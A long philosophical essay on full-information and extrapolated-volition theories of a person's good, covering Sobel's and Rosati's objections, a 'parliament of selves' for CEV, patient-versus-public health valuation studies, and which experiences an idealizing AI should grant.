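Beaulieu replies that the two may have more in common than Rosati allows. Rosati claimed that full-information accounts identify a person with their current motivations, and so cannot properly handle questions about what kind of person to become. Beaulieu would count a person's ideals among their motivations. If the obtuse man sometimes wishes he were kinder, his advisor can appeal to that wish, much as CEV would give weight to "the people we wished we were", but she has nothing to appeal to if he has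 never wished it.

Beaulieu also argues that full information would change a person's motivations for the better. This is plausible for someone who stops wanting to drink from a glass after learning that it contains bleach. But the argument risks being circular when it is used to defend a definition of a person's good. If a person's good is whatever the advisor would want for them, we need to know which advisor to trust before we can say that becoming like her is beneficial.

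Another approach is to limit what the advisor may recommend. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) argues that my informed self cannot want me to have a desire that would be irrational for me. I must be able to acquire the desire rationally, so the advice can rely only on information that my informed self could reliably convey to me.

Shemmer's limit makes the advice easier to accept, but it may also leave unused most of what the advisor learned by living the lives. Suppose she knows from experience why the monastery is worth ten years of Fred's time but cannot put this into words. Then she can only tell Fred that she has lived both lives and prefers the monastery. Fred could take her word, as Mary takes the word of the people who have visited the Mystery Closet. But he would first want to know whether the advisor cares about the things he cares about, which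 is Rosati's original question.

### Could a human being know that much?

Loeb traces the appeal of full-information theories to two intuitions, that a person's good must be connected to what motivates them and that a person's motivations improve when they are fully informed. Full-information theories try to satisfy both, but the case of the obtuse man shows how they can conflict. As his advisor learns more about how other people feel, her wishes become better informed but less connected to what motivates him.

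Loeb also thinks the theories require us to imagine something that conflicts with human psychology. Learning what the advisor is supposed to know would take many lifetimes, and no human memory could hold it all. We can say what Lonnie would want if he knew he was dehydrated, because people learn such things all the time and we know how they react. But nobody knows how a person would react to remembering a million lives, and the laws of human psychology may not allow anyone to remember that many.

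Gwern Branwen replies that the laws of psychology describe only one of the many kinds of mind that physics permits. A physical system could in principle store a million lives, so the advisor is not impossible. This seems right, but it leaves open how we should change Anne to make her such a system. Campbell quotes Velleman's point that a person would need significant psychological changes to know everything, and that many different changes might work. One version of Anne might cope with her memories because they are emotionally flat. Another might remember every feeling at full strength but have little capacity for distress. The two could easily disagree about motherhood, and we have no basis in the actual Anne for believing one over the other.

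Campbell can avoid this problem if every version of Anne would rank the lives the same way for satisfaction, but an advisor who has to want something for Anne cannot avoid it so easily. The problem is also much smaller when Anne only needs to learn a few facts, such as the location of a diamond, because telling her these doesn't require rebuilding her mind.

### Asking for less

Gwern Branwen's most useful reply is that Sobel's whole argument assumes the procedure must never make a mistake. Without this assumption, an advisor with amnesia can occasionally contradict herself, and an advisor who lives the lives in series can live slightly different lives from the real ones. Requiring this also seems too strict for any moral theory. Mathematicians have proved that no general method can work out, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. If a bomb would destroy a planet when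 a certain program stopped, even a perfectly sincere utilitarian might not be able to work out how urgent it was to disarm the bomb, but we would not usually reject utilitarianism for that reason.

Tolerating the advisor's mistakes helps only if some standard separate from her judgment makes them mistakes. In Campbell's model, the advisor is wrong if she ranks one life above another that actually felt better. But if a theory *defines* Anne's good as whatever her advisor wants for her, it has no separate standard for judging what the advisor wants, even when she wants it because she has half forgotten what motherhood was like.

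The theory could also require less information. Murphy suggests a more modest requirement might escape Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms. Norlin proposes that "full information" could mean everything the person is capable of knowing, and thinks Rosati might accept such a view. Rosati herself describes "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information.

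Under these conditions, Fred might stay at the monastery for a month, talk to the monks, and then think it over at home. He would not need an unusual memory, and he would still be recognizably Fred. But it is hard to decide where to stop adding experiences. Fred could learn what ten years in a monastery are like by spending ten years there, and he could learn what ten years at sea are like in the same way. But he cannot do both in the same ten years, and whichever he did first would affect how he experienced the other.

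Murphy drops the information requirement. On his view, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they actually desire. Other philosophers require information because they think desires based on false beliefs should not count, or that ignorance can keep people from wanting what would be good for them. Murphy argues that both reasons are mistaken. His theory has no advisor, so the objections to her do not apply to it. But it implies that the monastery cannot be good for Fred as long as he doesn't want it, however much he would come to love it. Anyone who finds that hard to believe has a reason to keep some information requirement.

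### A parliament of selves

Crazy88 and a co-author asked whether Sobel's objections also threaten CEV. A cleaned-up version of their piece, from 2013, carries the names Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson. They focused on CEV for a single person, since an AI might have to extrapolate individuals before it could combine their wishes. At first, all four objections seem to apply. Susan's extrapolated wishes would depend on her age when the AI started extrapolating. If some lives can be judged only by living them, the AI would seem to need the amnesia model, with its risk of madness. And if the extrapolated Susan thought the real Susan was better off dead, she would be an alarming guide for an AI with the power to act on her opinion.

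Their answer is to avoid having a single advisor. They adapt an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had proposed an imaginary parliament for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. An AI would proceed as follows:

1. It simulates many versions of the person, starting at different ages and following different paths through life.
2. It gives some of these versions seats in a parliament.
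3. The members vote on what the AI should do for the actual person, and can trade votes with one another.

Fred's parliament might include a monk, a sailor and a nurse. Suppose the monk cares a lot about quiet mornings and very little about where Fred lives, while the sailor mainly wants him to be near the sea. The monk could support a house on the coast in return for the sailor's vote against living next to the harbor. Unlike a simple majority vote, trading lets members give up what matters less to them for what matters more.

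The parliament deals with several of the objections. It assumes the selves will disagree, and has a way to turn their disagreement into a decision. Each member lives only one life, so no earlier life affects how a member experiences it, and nobody goes mad from regaining the memories of many lives at once. The parliament also seems to help with Rosati's first argument, which the two authors do not discuss. A sympathetic Fred and an obtuse Fred can each have a seat, so nobody has to be both. Her second argument still applies, because the actual Fred may not care what his parliament decides.

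Crazy88 and the co-author are less sure about the advisor who thinks the actual person would be better off dead. Members who have had magnificent lives might still look down on Fred's. Members with more ordinary lives could outvote them, but there would be fewer ordinary members if the AI greatly improved every version of Fred before giving it a seat.

The two authors say only that they would consider themselves better informed about their own values if they knew what their own parliaments had decided. They do not claim that the parliament defines Fred's good. Yudkowsky made a similar point in a comment on the post. He thought the parliament was attractive because it seemed to offer a workable way to turn a person's conflicting volitions into one coherent output, not because it was plausible as an ultimate theory of ethics.

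No member of the parliament can compare all the lives, a problem that Sobel's all-knowing advisor was meant to avoid. The monk has lived in a monastery but knows the sea only from reports. If some lives can be judged only by living them, he may misjudge the sailor's life, and the sailor may misjudge his. If the parliament votes on whether Fred should enter a monastery or go to sea, the monk and the sailor might each vote for the life they know. The nurse, who has lived neither life, would then cast the deciding vote. In a parliament of 100 members with 100 different lives, 98 of the votes would come from people who had lived neither.

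Even a member who has lived one of the options may vote against it. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes someone who will prefer being single if they marry and being married if they stay single. A parliament of these two selves would be tied, because each would vote for the life they had not lived. The members could instead report how they felt about their own lives while leading them, which is the standard Bykvist favors. But the AI would then have ratings of separate lives rather than comparisons between them, and would still have to decide whether a rating of 9 from the monk means the same as a 9 from the sailor.

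The AI could give some members two lives each. A Fred who had spent ten years as a monk and then ten at sea could compare the two directly. But this would bring back the problem with living lives in series, because he would experience life at sea as a former monk.

It also matters who gets a seat. Crazy88 and the co-author warn that if most of a person's possible lives would drive them insane, a random selection could lead to "a vote by the mad". And the AI would have to leave out nearly everyone. Someone who makes one two-way choice a year for 40 years has more than a trillion possible lives. If the AI chose members at random from these, the result would depend partly on how it counted them. Suppose Fred could enter any of 40 similar monasteries but had only one chance to go to sea. The monks would then greatly outnumber the sailors, although this says nothing about which life is better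 for him. (If the simulations had to be very accurate, the members might also be people to whom the AI owed something.)

According to crazy88 and the co-author, whether these flaws are fatal depends on whether the members together know enough to produce a good outcome, even if their judgments are imperfect. On some questions they probably would. If every Fred who had been to prison hated it, the others could safely trust them and vote against prison. Choosing between the monastery and the sea is harder, because the monk and the sailor may both be content, and neither knows what he is missing.

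## Living with illness or disability: what patients know and healthy people do not

Fred the monk and Fred the sailor are imaginary, but many real people have lived both with and without an illness. A woman whose kidneys fail at 45, for example, can compare life before and after. Since the 1970s, health researchers have asked such patients to value their condition, and healthy people to value the same condition from a description. These studies are the nearest thing we have to a real test of whether having an experience changes how people value it, and whether a description could have the same effect.

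The answers affect how governments spend money. *Whom should we ask?* (Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues, 2020) reports that the body advising the health service in England and Wales recommends using the general public's valuations of conditions described to them, while its Swedish counterpart prefers valuations from people who have the condition.

### Putting a number on a health state

Health economists usually value a condition on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is being dead. Their most common method is the *time trade-off*. An interviewer asks someone to choose between ten years with the condition and a shorter time in full health, then varies the shorter time until the two seem equally good. The value of the condition is the shorter time divided by ten years. For example, *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers* used this method to measure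 how the British public valued life with a disease that makes the skin blister.

Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, describe a survey of people with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which stools pass into a bag. The patients imagined that they had 120 months to live, and said how many they would give up to have normal bowels for the rest. The median answer was 18 months, so the value of life with a colostomy was:

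(120 − 18) / 120 = 0.85

The *standard gamble* uses risk instead of time. The person imagines a treatment that will either restore full health or kill them, and says how large a risk of death they would accept. Someone who would accept a risk of at most 15 percent also values the condition at 0.85.

Both methods measure what people would choose, as an idealization procedure does, but the answers depend on more than the condition. Two patients might find their colostomies equally annoying, yet one might refuse to give up even a month of life because she wants to see her grandson grow up. A simpler method is to ask people to rate a condition, or their own mood, on a numbered scale.

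### The moods of dialysis patients

In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) studied 49 people with kidney failure who had their blood filtered by a machine three times a week, for about three hours each time. The researchers matched each patient with a healthy person of the same race and sex and similar age and education. For a week, all 98 carried a handheld computer that beeped at random times during the day. At each beep, they rated their mood from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant).

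At the end of the week, everyone read a description of a dialysis patient's life and estimated what their mood would be if they lived it. Most of the healthy people were told to imagine that they had already been on dialysis for at least a year. The patients also estimated what their mood would be if they had never had kidney trouble.

| Average mood | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
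| Estimated for the dialysis life described | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Estimated for a life without kidney disease | 1.16 | Not asked |

The difference in measured mood could easily be due to chance, although the study was too small to rule out a modest real difference. The healthy people expected to feel bad on average on dialysis, but the patients felt fairly good. Only 35 percent of the patients the researchers approached took part, but those who declined reported a similar average mood on a short questionnaire.

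The description seems to have been fair, because the patients' estimate for it was almost identical to their estimate for a typical week of their own. The healthy people read the same description and drew a very different conclusion. This is good evidence that a short, accurate description can leave people badly wrong about how they would feel. It is weaker evidence that they needed to know what dialysis is like, because they could have corrected their estimate by reading the patients' average, just as the women in Gilbert's speed-dating experiment did better with a stranger's rating.

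The patients were wrong about health, too. They thought they would average 1.16 if they had never been ill, but the healthy people averaged 0.83. Most of the patients had presumably been healthy for decades, but that experience had not given them an accurate idea of how healthy people feel. Riis and colleagues suggest that the patients may have imagined the joy of recovering and assumed that it would last.

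### How large the gap is

The difference is usually much smaller when researchers ask about trade-offs. Peeters and Stiggelbout (2010), in *Health State Valuations of Patients and the General Public Analytically Compared*, combined the results of 30 studies. Patients valued health states 0.05 higher than other people did on the time trade-off, which is equivalent to six months in ten years, and 0.04 higher on rating scales. The standard gamble showed no difference.

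*Differences in health state valuation for small, low-risk thyroid cancer* (2025) found a gap of nearly the same size. In it, 72 survivors of thyroid cancer and 70 members of the public valued ten written descriptions of life with a small thyroid cancer. The survivors gave higher values to all ten. Adjusted for age, sex and income, the average difference was 0.044, or about five months in ten years. Both groups read the same text, so the difference must have come from something the survivors brought to it. But no survivor had lived through all ten situations, and people who have recovered from cancer may be more hopeful about it than those who have not.

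Descriptions may also leave out much of what patients value. According to the thyroid study, the 2010 analysis found no difference when patients and the public both used the time trade-off to value hypothetical descriptions. The patients gave higher values only when valuing their own health. *Valuing Health* (Peeters and Stiggelbout, 2009), a study of 129 people with rheumatoid arthritis, starts from a similar finding, that patients value their own condition more highly than a researcher's written version of it. A written version might mention stiff hands and trouble getting dressed, but it would not mention that the patient sings in a choir on Tuesdays, and the patient may not think of the choir while reading it.

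Experience of a health state can raise or lower the value people give it. In *Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn's disease*, patients valued severe bowel disease at 0.73, compared with the public's 0.65, but the two groups almost agreed about the mild form. In *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005) found that people in pain gave pain a lower value than people who were not. The researchers had expected this because pain has no clear outward sign. *Investigating the importance of EQ-5D domains and two bolt-on items* (2025) reports a related pattern among people with acute leukemia, who gave less weight than the public to mobility and self-care, and relatively more to pain and anxiety.

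Healthy people may give too much weight to a wheelchair or a colostomy bag because they can picture it easily, but find it hard to picture pain that never stops. This may be a better explanation than illness merely making people more cheerful, since we would then expect patients to rate life with pain more highly too.

### Prompting healthy people to think about adaptation

Peter Ubel, a physician who worked on the dialysis study, and his colleagues tried to correct healthy people's predictions with a short exercise. As Loewenstein and Ubel describe it, people recalled good and bad events in their lives, then considered whether their feelings had grown stronger or weaker over time and whether the lasting effect was larger or smaller than they would have predicted. Afterward, they gave higher ratings to the quality of life with paraplegia or an amputated lower leg.

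The exercise can improve people's predictions without giving them any experiential knowledge of paraplegia. A man might remember that he was miserable when his marriage ended but felt much better two years later, and infer that he would eventually get used to a wheelchair.

It is less clear that the exercise changes what people would choose. Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel (2005), in *The impact of considering adaptation in health state valuation*, tested it on 359 people using the person trade-off, which asks how many people with a condition a program would have to save to be as good as one that saves a given number of healthy people. The exercise raised how much people valued saving patients with paraplegia. It also nearly removed the difference in value between saving patients who already had paraplegia and saving patients who would develop it, leaving the two values within 2 percent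 of each other.

Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel then ran a larger trial with 1,117 people, reported in *Considering adaptation in preference elicitations* (2008). Participants valued paraplegia, colostomy, below-the-knee amputation and chronic pain, using the time trade-off or the standard gamble. This time the exercise had no significant effect on the values for any of the four conditions. The results may differ because the first trial's questions were about saving strangers, whom people may be reluctant to value less because of a disability, while the second trial's were about what people would sacrifice to avoid a condition themselves.

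The researchers suggest that the exercise changes what people think an illness would feel like, but not how much they would give up to avoid it. This would make sense if people want more than a good mood. Loewenstein and Ubel point out that illness limits what people can do, and people care about this even when they have adapted emotionally. Patients seem to care about it too. The colostomy patients who would give up 18 months were in much the same mood as other people, and many dialysis patients in earlier studies said they would give up more than half their remaining years for working kidneys. *Thinking about it*, which draws on 1,173 American survey responses, found that the amount of time people would give up was related to how often and how intensely they had negative thoughts about their health.

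If an AI corrected a healthy person's forecast of their mood with a disability, the person's choice might hardly change. The AI could not conclude from this that the choice was well informed, because the person might be just as wrong about what the disability would stop them from doing.

### Former colostomy patients

Some colostomies are temporary, so some patients return to normal bowel function. In *Misremembering colostomies?*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 195 colostomy patients by mail, including 100 whose normal bowel function had been surgically restored, and 567 members of the public online. The former patients gave life with a colostomy a much lower value than current patients did, similar to the public's. The two patient groups should have roughly agreed if having lived with a colostomy were enough to know its value. *Systematic review of health state utility values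 for economic evaluation*, which covers studies of bowel cancer, reports a gap of 0.20 between former and current patients, equivalent to two years of life in every ten.

This disagreement between current and former patients complicates any test that defers to people who have had both experiences, such as the one John Stuart Mill proposed for comparing pleasures. Former patients have lived both with and without a colostomy, and so have nearly all current patients, so both groups qualify as judges. The obvious difference between them is whether they have a colostomy when they are asked.

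The same choice arises for an idealization procedure that gives people new experiences. If an AI gave the idealized Fred a colostomy and asked him a few years later how much he valued life with it, he would probably value that life more highly than if the AI had reversed the colostomy before asking. Sobel's advisor with amnesia, who remembers all her lives at the end, would be in a former patient's position for almost every life she had lived.

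Smith and colleagues suspect that the former patients gave lower values because they relied on a theory that colostomies make people unhappy instead of recalling how they had felt. *A comparison of conventional and retrospective measures of change in symptoms* gives this some support, because it followed the same patients before and after an operation. At follow-up, hernia patients' symptoms had improved by an average of 20.6 points on a checklist, but the patients overestimated the improvement by 10.5 points because they remembered their earlier symptoms as worse than they had reported at the time. However, remembering too many symptoms is not quite the same as undervaluing life with a colostomy.

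The former patients may also have had a worse time. Carnegie Mellon University's *Optimism* describes a later study that followed people with reversible and irreversible colostomies for six months and found that people adapt poorly to a condition they believe is temporary. A man who expects surgery in the spring has little reason to learn to live with the bag or to tell his friends about it. Even if he remembered those months accurately, his memories would be a reliable guide only to life with a temporary colostomy.

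A third possibility is that the former patients remember their lives as patients correctly but now judge them by different standards. Going swimming without planning ahead may seem essential to someone who can do it every week but a minor luxury to someone who gave it up years ago.

Smith and colleagues compared different people, so their survey cannot separate these explanations. It would be better to ask the same patients to value life with a colostomy while they had one and again after its reversal, and to sample their moods throughout. If patients recalled their moods correctly but still gave lower valuations after the reversal, we could rule out bad memory, but we would still have to decide which valuation to believe.

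### Why current patients give higher values

Healthy people could be making two mistakes. They may forget that they would adapt, as the effect of Ubel's exercise on their ratings suggests. Or they may focus on what a disability would change, such as climbing stairs, and ignore what it would leave the same, such as their friends and the taste of coffee. Riis and colleagues cite evidence that the second mistake is the less likely explanation.

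Patients' answers could also mislead if patients use the mood scale differently from healthy people. Someone who spends nine hours a week attached to a dialysis machine may call an ordinary afternoon "very pleasant" when a healthy person in the same mood would rate it lower. Riis and colleagues doubted this but could not rule it out.

Loewenstein and Ubel tested whether patients rate life with their disease more highly simply because they give higher numbers in general. They asked patients with diabetes or emphysema, and people without these diseases, to rate 26 other circumstances, including dandruff, a long commute and quadriplegia. The patients did not rate these circumstances more highly than the other group did. They also ranked their own disease as less severe compared with the rest of the list, which a general shift in the scale could not explain. Patients do not seem to exaggerate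 their well-being for their doctors either. In a telephone survey, people with Parkinson's disease reported the same life satisfaction whether they thought the call came from their clinic or from university researchers who knew nothing about their illness.

Patients and healthy people could also disagree without either being mistaken. *Prospect theory*, a psychological account of how people make choices, holds that people judge gains and losses relative to their current situation. *It must be awful for them* applies this to health. A healthy person sees paraplegia as a loss, whereas someone who already has it sees walking as a gain, so the two may put different values on being able to walk.

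Adaptation also has limits. The blog post *Bumps on the Treadmill* quotes a research review reporting that people with spinal cord injuries are less happy than the general population, by a moderate to large amount. Patients can even overestimate how much they will adapt. In *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?*, people with recent spinal cord injuries expected their rating of their own health to rise by 0.16 between the first and third interviews, but it rose by only 0.06.

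The remaining explanation is that patients have learned something true about life with the condition. This is the hardest explanation to test, because patients learn this while they are also getting used to the condition and changing what they hope for. Comparing patients with healthy people measures all of these effects together.

### Knowledge or adaptive preference

An *adaptive preference* is one formed because better options are out of reach, like the fox in the fable who cannot get the grapes and decides they are sour. Philosophers often use the more serious example of a slave who has come to prefer slavery. Helgesson and colleagues found this "happy slave" argument in the literature on valuing health. Its supporters conclude that a patient's satisfaction does not show that their condition is good.

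In *The Minority Body* (2016), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues against this conclusion for physical disability. She holds that being disabled makes someone different but does not by itself make them worse off, and that we should take seriously what disabled people say about their own lives. To dismiss their satisfaction as adaptive, we must already believe that disability is bad, which is the point in dispute. We could dismiss a gay man's contentment in a town where nearly everyone else is straight on the same grounds.

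Barnes's critics can reply that some forms of adaptation involve mistakes we can identify without first deciding whether disability is bad. *The role of adaptation to disability and disease in health state valuation*, by Menzel, Dolan and colleagues, discusses which kinds of adaptation should count when we value health. Helgesson and colleagues report that its examples include patients who cannot admit how poorly their bodies work and patients who have forgotten what full health would let them do. Both groups are ignorant of something relevant, but a healthy person who cannot imagine enjoying life in a wheelchair may be too, so this reply gives no reason to prefer the healthy person's judgment.

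The trade-off studies provide some evidence that colostomy patients are not like the fox, who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour. These patients would give up 18 months of life for normal bowels, so they have not talked themselves into thinking that health is worthless. This makes their reports of good moods more believable. It also suggests that most of them consider a colostomy worse than normal health, which makes it hard to extend Barnes's view to their condition. Barnes could answer that they may be willing to give up some of that time because the bag disgusts other people. They may also be willing to give up too much time if they overestimate how happy healthy people are, as the dialysis patients did.

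Unlike people who become disabled later in life, people disabled from birth have not adapted to a loss, so there is less reason to suspect that adaptation explains their positive view of their lives. But they have never lived without the disability and know that life only by description.

Stolk and van Nooten (2005), in *Values for Resource Allocation Should Expose the Adaptation Process, Not the Outcome*, argue for looking at how people adapt as well as at the value they arrive at. Suppose four people with paraplegia all value their lives at 0.9:

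- The first has become so skilled with a wheelchair that she can do nearly everything she did before.
- The second used to cycle and now races in a wheelchair.
- The third has stopped expecting much from life.
- The fourth used to love climbing and now cares far more about chess.

The first two people have discovered possibilities that a healthy person would want to know about before putting a value on life with paraplegia. An AI could describe these possibilities in words, and could probably do so without conveying what using a wheelchair is like. Most people would hesitate to rely on the third person's rating of 0.9, though he may be right that his old hopes only made him miserable.

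After reviewing 82 articles, Helgesson and colleagues do not consider the matter settled, but they conclude that patients are the more accurate source, mainly because patients are better informed about their condition. They set aside several popular arguments for using the public's values, such as the argument that taxpayers should decide how to spend their money. Those arguments are about who should have a say over health policy, and people can deserve a say without knowing what a condition is like.

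Better information does not settle the case of the chess player. A healthy climber might learn everything he could tell her and still prefer losing five years of her life to losing the use of her legs. He would think she was giving up far too much, but both could be right about what paraplegia is like.

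## The heroin user's verdict: which experiences should be granted?

The chess player with paraplegia could tell the climber that his life is good, and she would have some reason to listen. A man addicted to heroin might recommend heroin just as warmly, but few people would take that as a reason to try it. Yudkowsky used this example in 2013 in reply to Sobel's argument that an advisor must live some lives to judge them. He imagined an addicted version of himself who thought heroin was "an absolutely great idea". An AI could easily predict this opinion, and the addicted Yudkowsky would know what heroin is like. But the actual Yudkowsky did not want an AI to treat the overpowering desire that heroin would create as a reason to give it to him.

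Many real heroin users wish they could stop, so the example works best with an imaginary user who has a safe supply and no regrets. He is sincere, and he knows what heroin feels like, which people who have never taken it don't. If we still want to discount his verdict, an idealization procedure needs some way to decide which experiences to grant and how far to trust a person's judgment after them.

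### Judging a future self by present values

Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should model how a person's present values judge future experiences. Those values can include a wish to have one's new desires fulfilled. He rejected "direct empathy" with future selves, in which the AI would copy their impulses into the person's volition at full strength.

Suppose Fred's strongest desire today, with a strength of 10, is to spend time with his daughter. On heroin, he would want the drug with a strength of 100. With direct empathy, the desire for heroin outweighs the desire to see his daughter by 100 to 10. On Yudkowsky's standard, the 100 is only a fact about what heroin would do to Fred. Today's Fred considers that fact, realizes he would miss his daughter's birthday to get a dose, and is horrified. In Pettigrew's terms, a later self gets only as much weight as the present self wants to give it.

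Yudkowsky conceded that this moves Sobel's problem without solving it. The AI must now build something that cares about Fred's future selves much as Fred does, but doesn't take on their impulses. This is difficult because caring about someone sometimes means letting them change your mind. A father may come to like drumming because his son loves it, but he would not come to like heroin because his son loved it, and nobody has written down the rule he follows in treating the two differently.

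### Someone who has never had a friend

Nora has never had a friend and spends her evenings doing crosswords. She has read that friends talk for hours about nothing much, borrow money, and cause a lot of grief when they move away. By her present values, crosswords are better than friendship. The AI predicts that after a year of friendship she would call it the best thing in her life.

Her case looks like Fred's. Neither wants the experience now, and both would want it intensely afterwards, for reasons they can't fully grasp beforehand. If the AI rejects heroin because Fred's present values don't endorse the desire it would create, it should apparently reject Nora's friend too. The AI would then preserve the ignorance that idealization is supposed to cure. The same could happen to someone who had never heard music and saw no point in sitting through an hour-long concert.

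A defender of present values could reply that Nora already wants to be happy, and the AI can tell her that friends make people like her happy. That may well be enough to get her a friend. But heroin with a safe supply might also make her happy, so her desire for happiness may support granting the drug too. Nora could have grounds for choosing only the friend if she also valued, for example, understanding other people. The result then depends on what she happens to care about before she has had much chance to find out.

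In 2004, Yudkowsky described a similar problem for whole societies. He imagined Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Some would be glad that slavery was gone, but even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage. He asked whether the past should have "a veto over the future", and expected any good future to include something that would horrify people today.

Yudkowsky's 2004 essay also has a rule that treats encouragement and prevention differently. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves will place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. In Nora's case, the AI might sensibly stop her from moving permanently to an uninhabited island, but it would not push her into a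 friendship, so she would still be alone with her crosswords.

### Five filters

The AI could also filter experiences by some test other than whether the person's present values favor them. The table applies five such filters to heroin, torture, religious conversion, a first friendship and a psychedelic session. A psychedelic session here means a few hours on a drug such as psilocybin, which can leave people with new convictions about what matters. The entries are inferences, since nobody proposed these filters with all five cases in mind.

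| Filter | Heroin | Torture | Conversion | Psychedelic session | First friendship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill's judges would recommend it | No | No | Few qualified judges | Depends on the judges | Yes |
| The person would consent | Usually no | No | Usually no | Varies | Perhaps not |
| It informs and does not merely cause desire | A first dose, but not addiction | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Yes |
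| It occurs in a representative sample of lives | In a few | In a few | In many, to different faiths | In some | In nearly all |
| The person wants its effects to count | Usually no | Usually no | Depends on their view of faith | Depends on their view of drugs | Probably, once they have a friend |

**Mill's judges.** In *Utilitarianism*, Mill held that one pleasure is more desirable than another if all or almost all who have experienced both decidedly prefer it, regardless of any feeling of moral obligation to prefer it. If these judges disagree, the majority decides. Mill also thought that only people who have felt two pains can say which is worse. An AI that followed the judges could learn that torture is terrible without giving anyone the experience.

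Mill required judges of two pleasures to have experienced both and to be equally capable of enjoying both. The heroin user has lived with and without the drug, but it may have left him unable to enjoy much else, so he may not qualify. Mill made a similar point about people who lose their youthful enthusiasm for noble things. He called the capacity for nobler feelings "a very tender plant", and thought people settle for inferior pleasures once they can no longer enjoy any others.

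This deals neatly with heroin, but it gives a lot of power to whoever decides which judges have lost their capacity. If a professor gives up novels for darts and says darts is better, Mill can reply that the professor can no longer enjoy novels. Darts players can say much the same about a professor who finds darts boring. A religious believer may think unbelievers are unable to perceive God, while a former believer may think converts have lost the ability to doubt. Few people remain equally open to both. Even judges who seem qualified may disagree, as current and former colostomy patients do.

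A **consent** rule would grant only the experiences that a person would agree to have, so strangers wouldn't make the decision. It would rule out torture for almost everyone. But Nora might refuse a friend, and a curious teenager might accept heroin.

Sobel describes a proposal by Rosati that suggests a better version. It relies on the desires people would have under conditions they themselves find authoritative, at least when sober and aware. The AI would then ask Nora when she would trust her own opinion of friendship, rather than whether she wants a friend. She might well answer that she would trust it more after having a friend, just as people trust their opinion of an unfamiliar food more after tasting it. But hardly any sober person would say they would trust their opinion of heroin more once addicted.

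This is the most promising of the five filters, because it can separate Nora's case from Fred's without anyone else deciding what is good for them. It works less well for conversion, because people disagree about whether prayer helps a person see clearly or fool themselves. The filter also needs someone who can answer the question. Yudkowsky worried in 2004 that the extrapolated wishes of a six-month-old baby might not include becoming an adult.

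A first dose of heroin teaches someone what the euphoria is like, but repeated doses might keep causing craving even if they taught the user nothing new. An AI could perhaps grant the first dose and leave out the addiction. But someone who has never been addicted may badly underestimate craving, so there is a case for granting some experience of it too.

Torture is an awkward case for this filter because an hour of it would be extremely informative. Someone who had been through it might support a ban on torture much more strongly. If we don't want the AI to grant that experience, we need a separate limit on suffering.

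It is also hard to tell whether an experience has informed someone. A psychedelic session might leave a lawyer convinced that her career doesn't matter. The drug may have helped her notice something true, or it may only have weakened her ambition. We could explain to her how the drug works and see whether the conviction survives. But cravings and love for a friend both usually survive an explanation of the brain chemistry behind them, so if her conviction survived too, we still wouldn't know which the drug had done.

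The AI could instead draw a representative sample of experiences at random from real human lives and give them to different versions of the person, so nobody would have to judge which experiences are worthwhile. If five lives in every thousand included heroin addiction, addicted versions would have only five of every thousand votes, and nearly all the other versions would have experienced friendship.

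But we can learn little about whether an experience is worth having from how common it is. If most people gave up their friends for television, friendship would almost disappear from the sample without becoming less valuable. The sample would also contain more converts to large religions than to small ones, although a religion's size is weak evidence that it is true. Someone must also decide whether to sample from people alive today or from everyone who has ever lived.

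Under CEV's clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", the AI asks whether Fred wants a desire included in his volition before it works out what that volition is. The separate clause "were more the people we wished we were" can also exclude desires. In Yudkowsky's example for this clause, Fred decides to kill a man named Steve, supposedly because Steve hurts people. The AI finds that his real motive is hatred. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow it. When the AI models him with less hatred, he is horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky would leave it out of Fred's volition.

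Under either clause, the AI could leave out a craving for heroin Fred did not want, even if it had granted the experience of taking the drug. Yudkowsky also suggests that the AI might decline to extrapolate some cultural influences, such as a search for the most appealing trash-talk television show. But a member of a cult might want to exclude every doubt outsiders could give him. Yudkowsky has the question of what to include settled early in the order of evaluation, so the person answering it may still know fairly little.

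### Needing the experience to choose the experience

Nora may be unable to tell whether friendship is worth experiencing until she has experienced it. If the AI gives her a friend to help her decide, it has already made that choice for her. Trying heroin might also change the standards she uses to judge it.

Yudkowsky discussed a general version of this circle in 2004, after a questioner suggested that a rare, wiser person's vision might be a better goal than everyone's collective volition. He answered that the AI can learn what "wiser" means only from people's own judgments of wisdom. It can't ask how you would define "flongy", a word he made up, if you were flongier, because it would need a definition before it could make you flongier. But it can ask how you would define wisdom if you knew more and thought faster. The AI then extrapolates a self who is wiser by that definition, asks that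 self for a new one, and repeats this until it reaches a steady state. It also keeps track of how far each self is from the original person.

In Nora's case, the process might begin with facts about friendship that lead her to try an hour's conversation with a stranger. After the conversation, she decides to try a weekend away with an acquaintance, and a few steps later she has a friend. At each step, she has enough experience to judge the next one, so this works better than asking her about friendship at the start.

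But small steps could also lead to heroin. Someone might try wine, then a friend's leftover painkillers, then stronger pills, and approve of each step after taking the one before. The process could even reach a steady state there, since a contented user who wants only heroin has no reason to revise his standards. A monk and an atheist might each be just as settled in their views. People who begin with slightly different experiences could end up with very different values.

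Yudkowsky accepted that different starting definitions might lead to different self-consistent endpoints. He suggested the AI could look for one that obviously stood out as best. If several were each best by their own standards, he thought that would be acceptable as long as people ended up in what he called a "Nice Place to Live". This seems fine for choosing between two good futures. But to rule out the heroin user's endpoint because it isn't nice, we need some standard other than the user's own.

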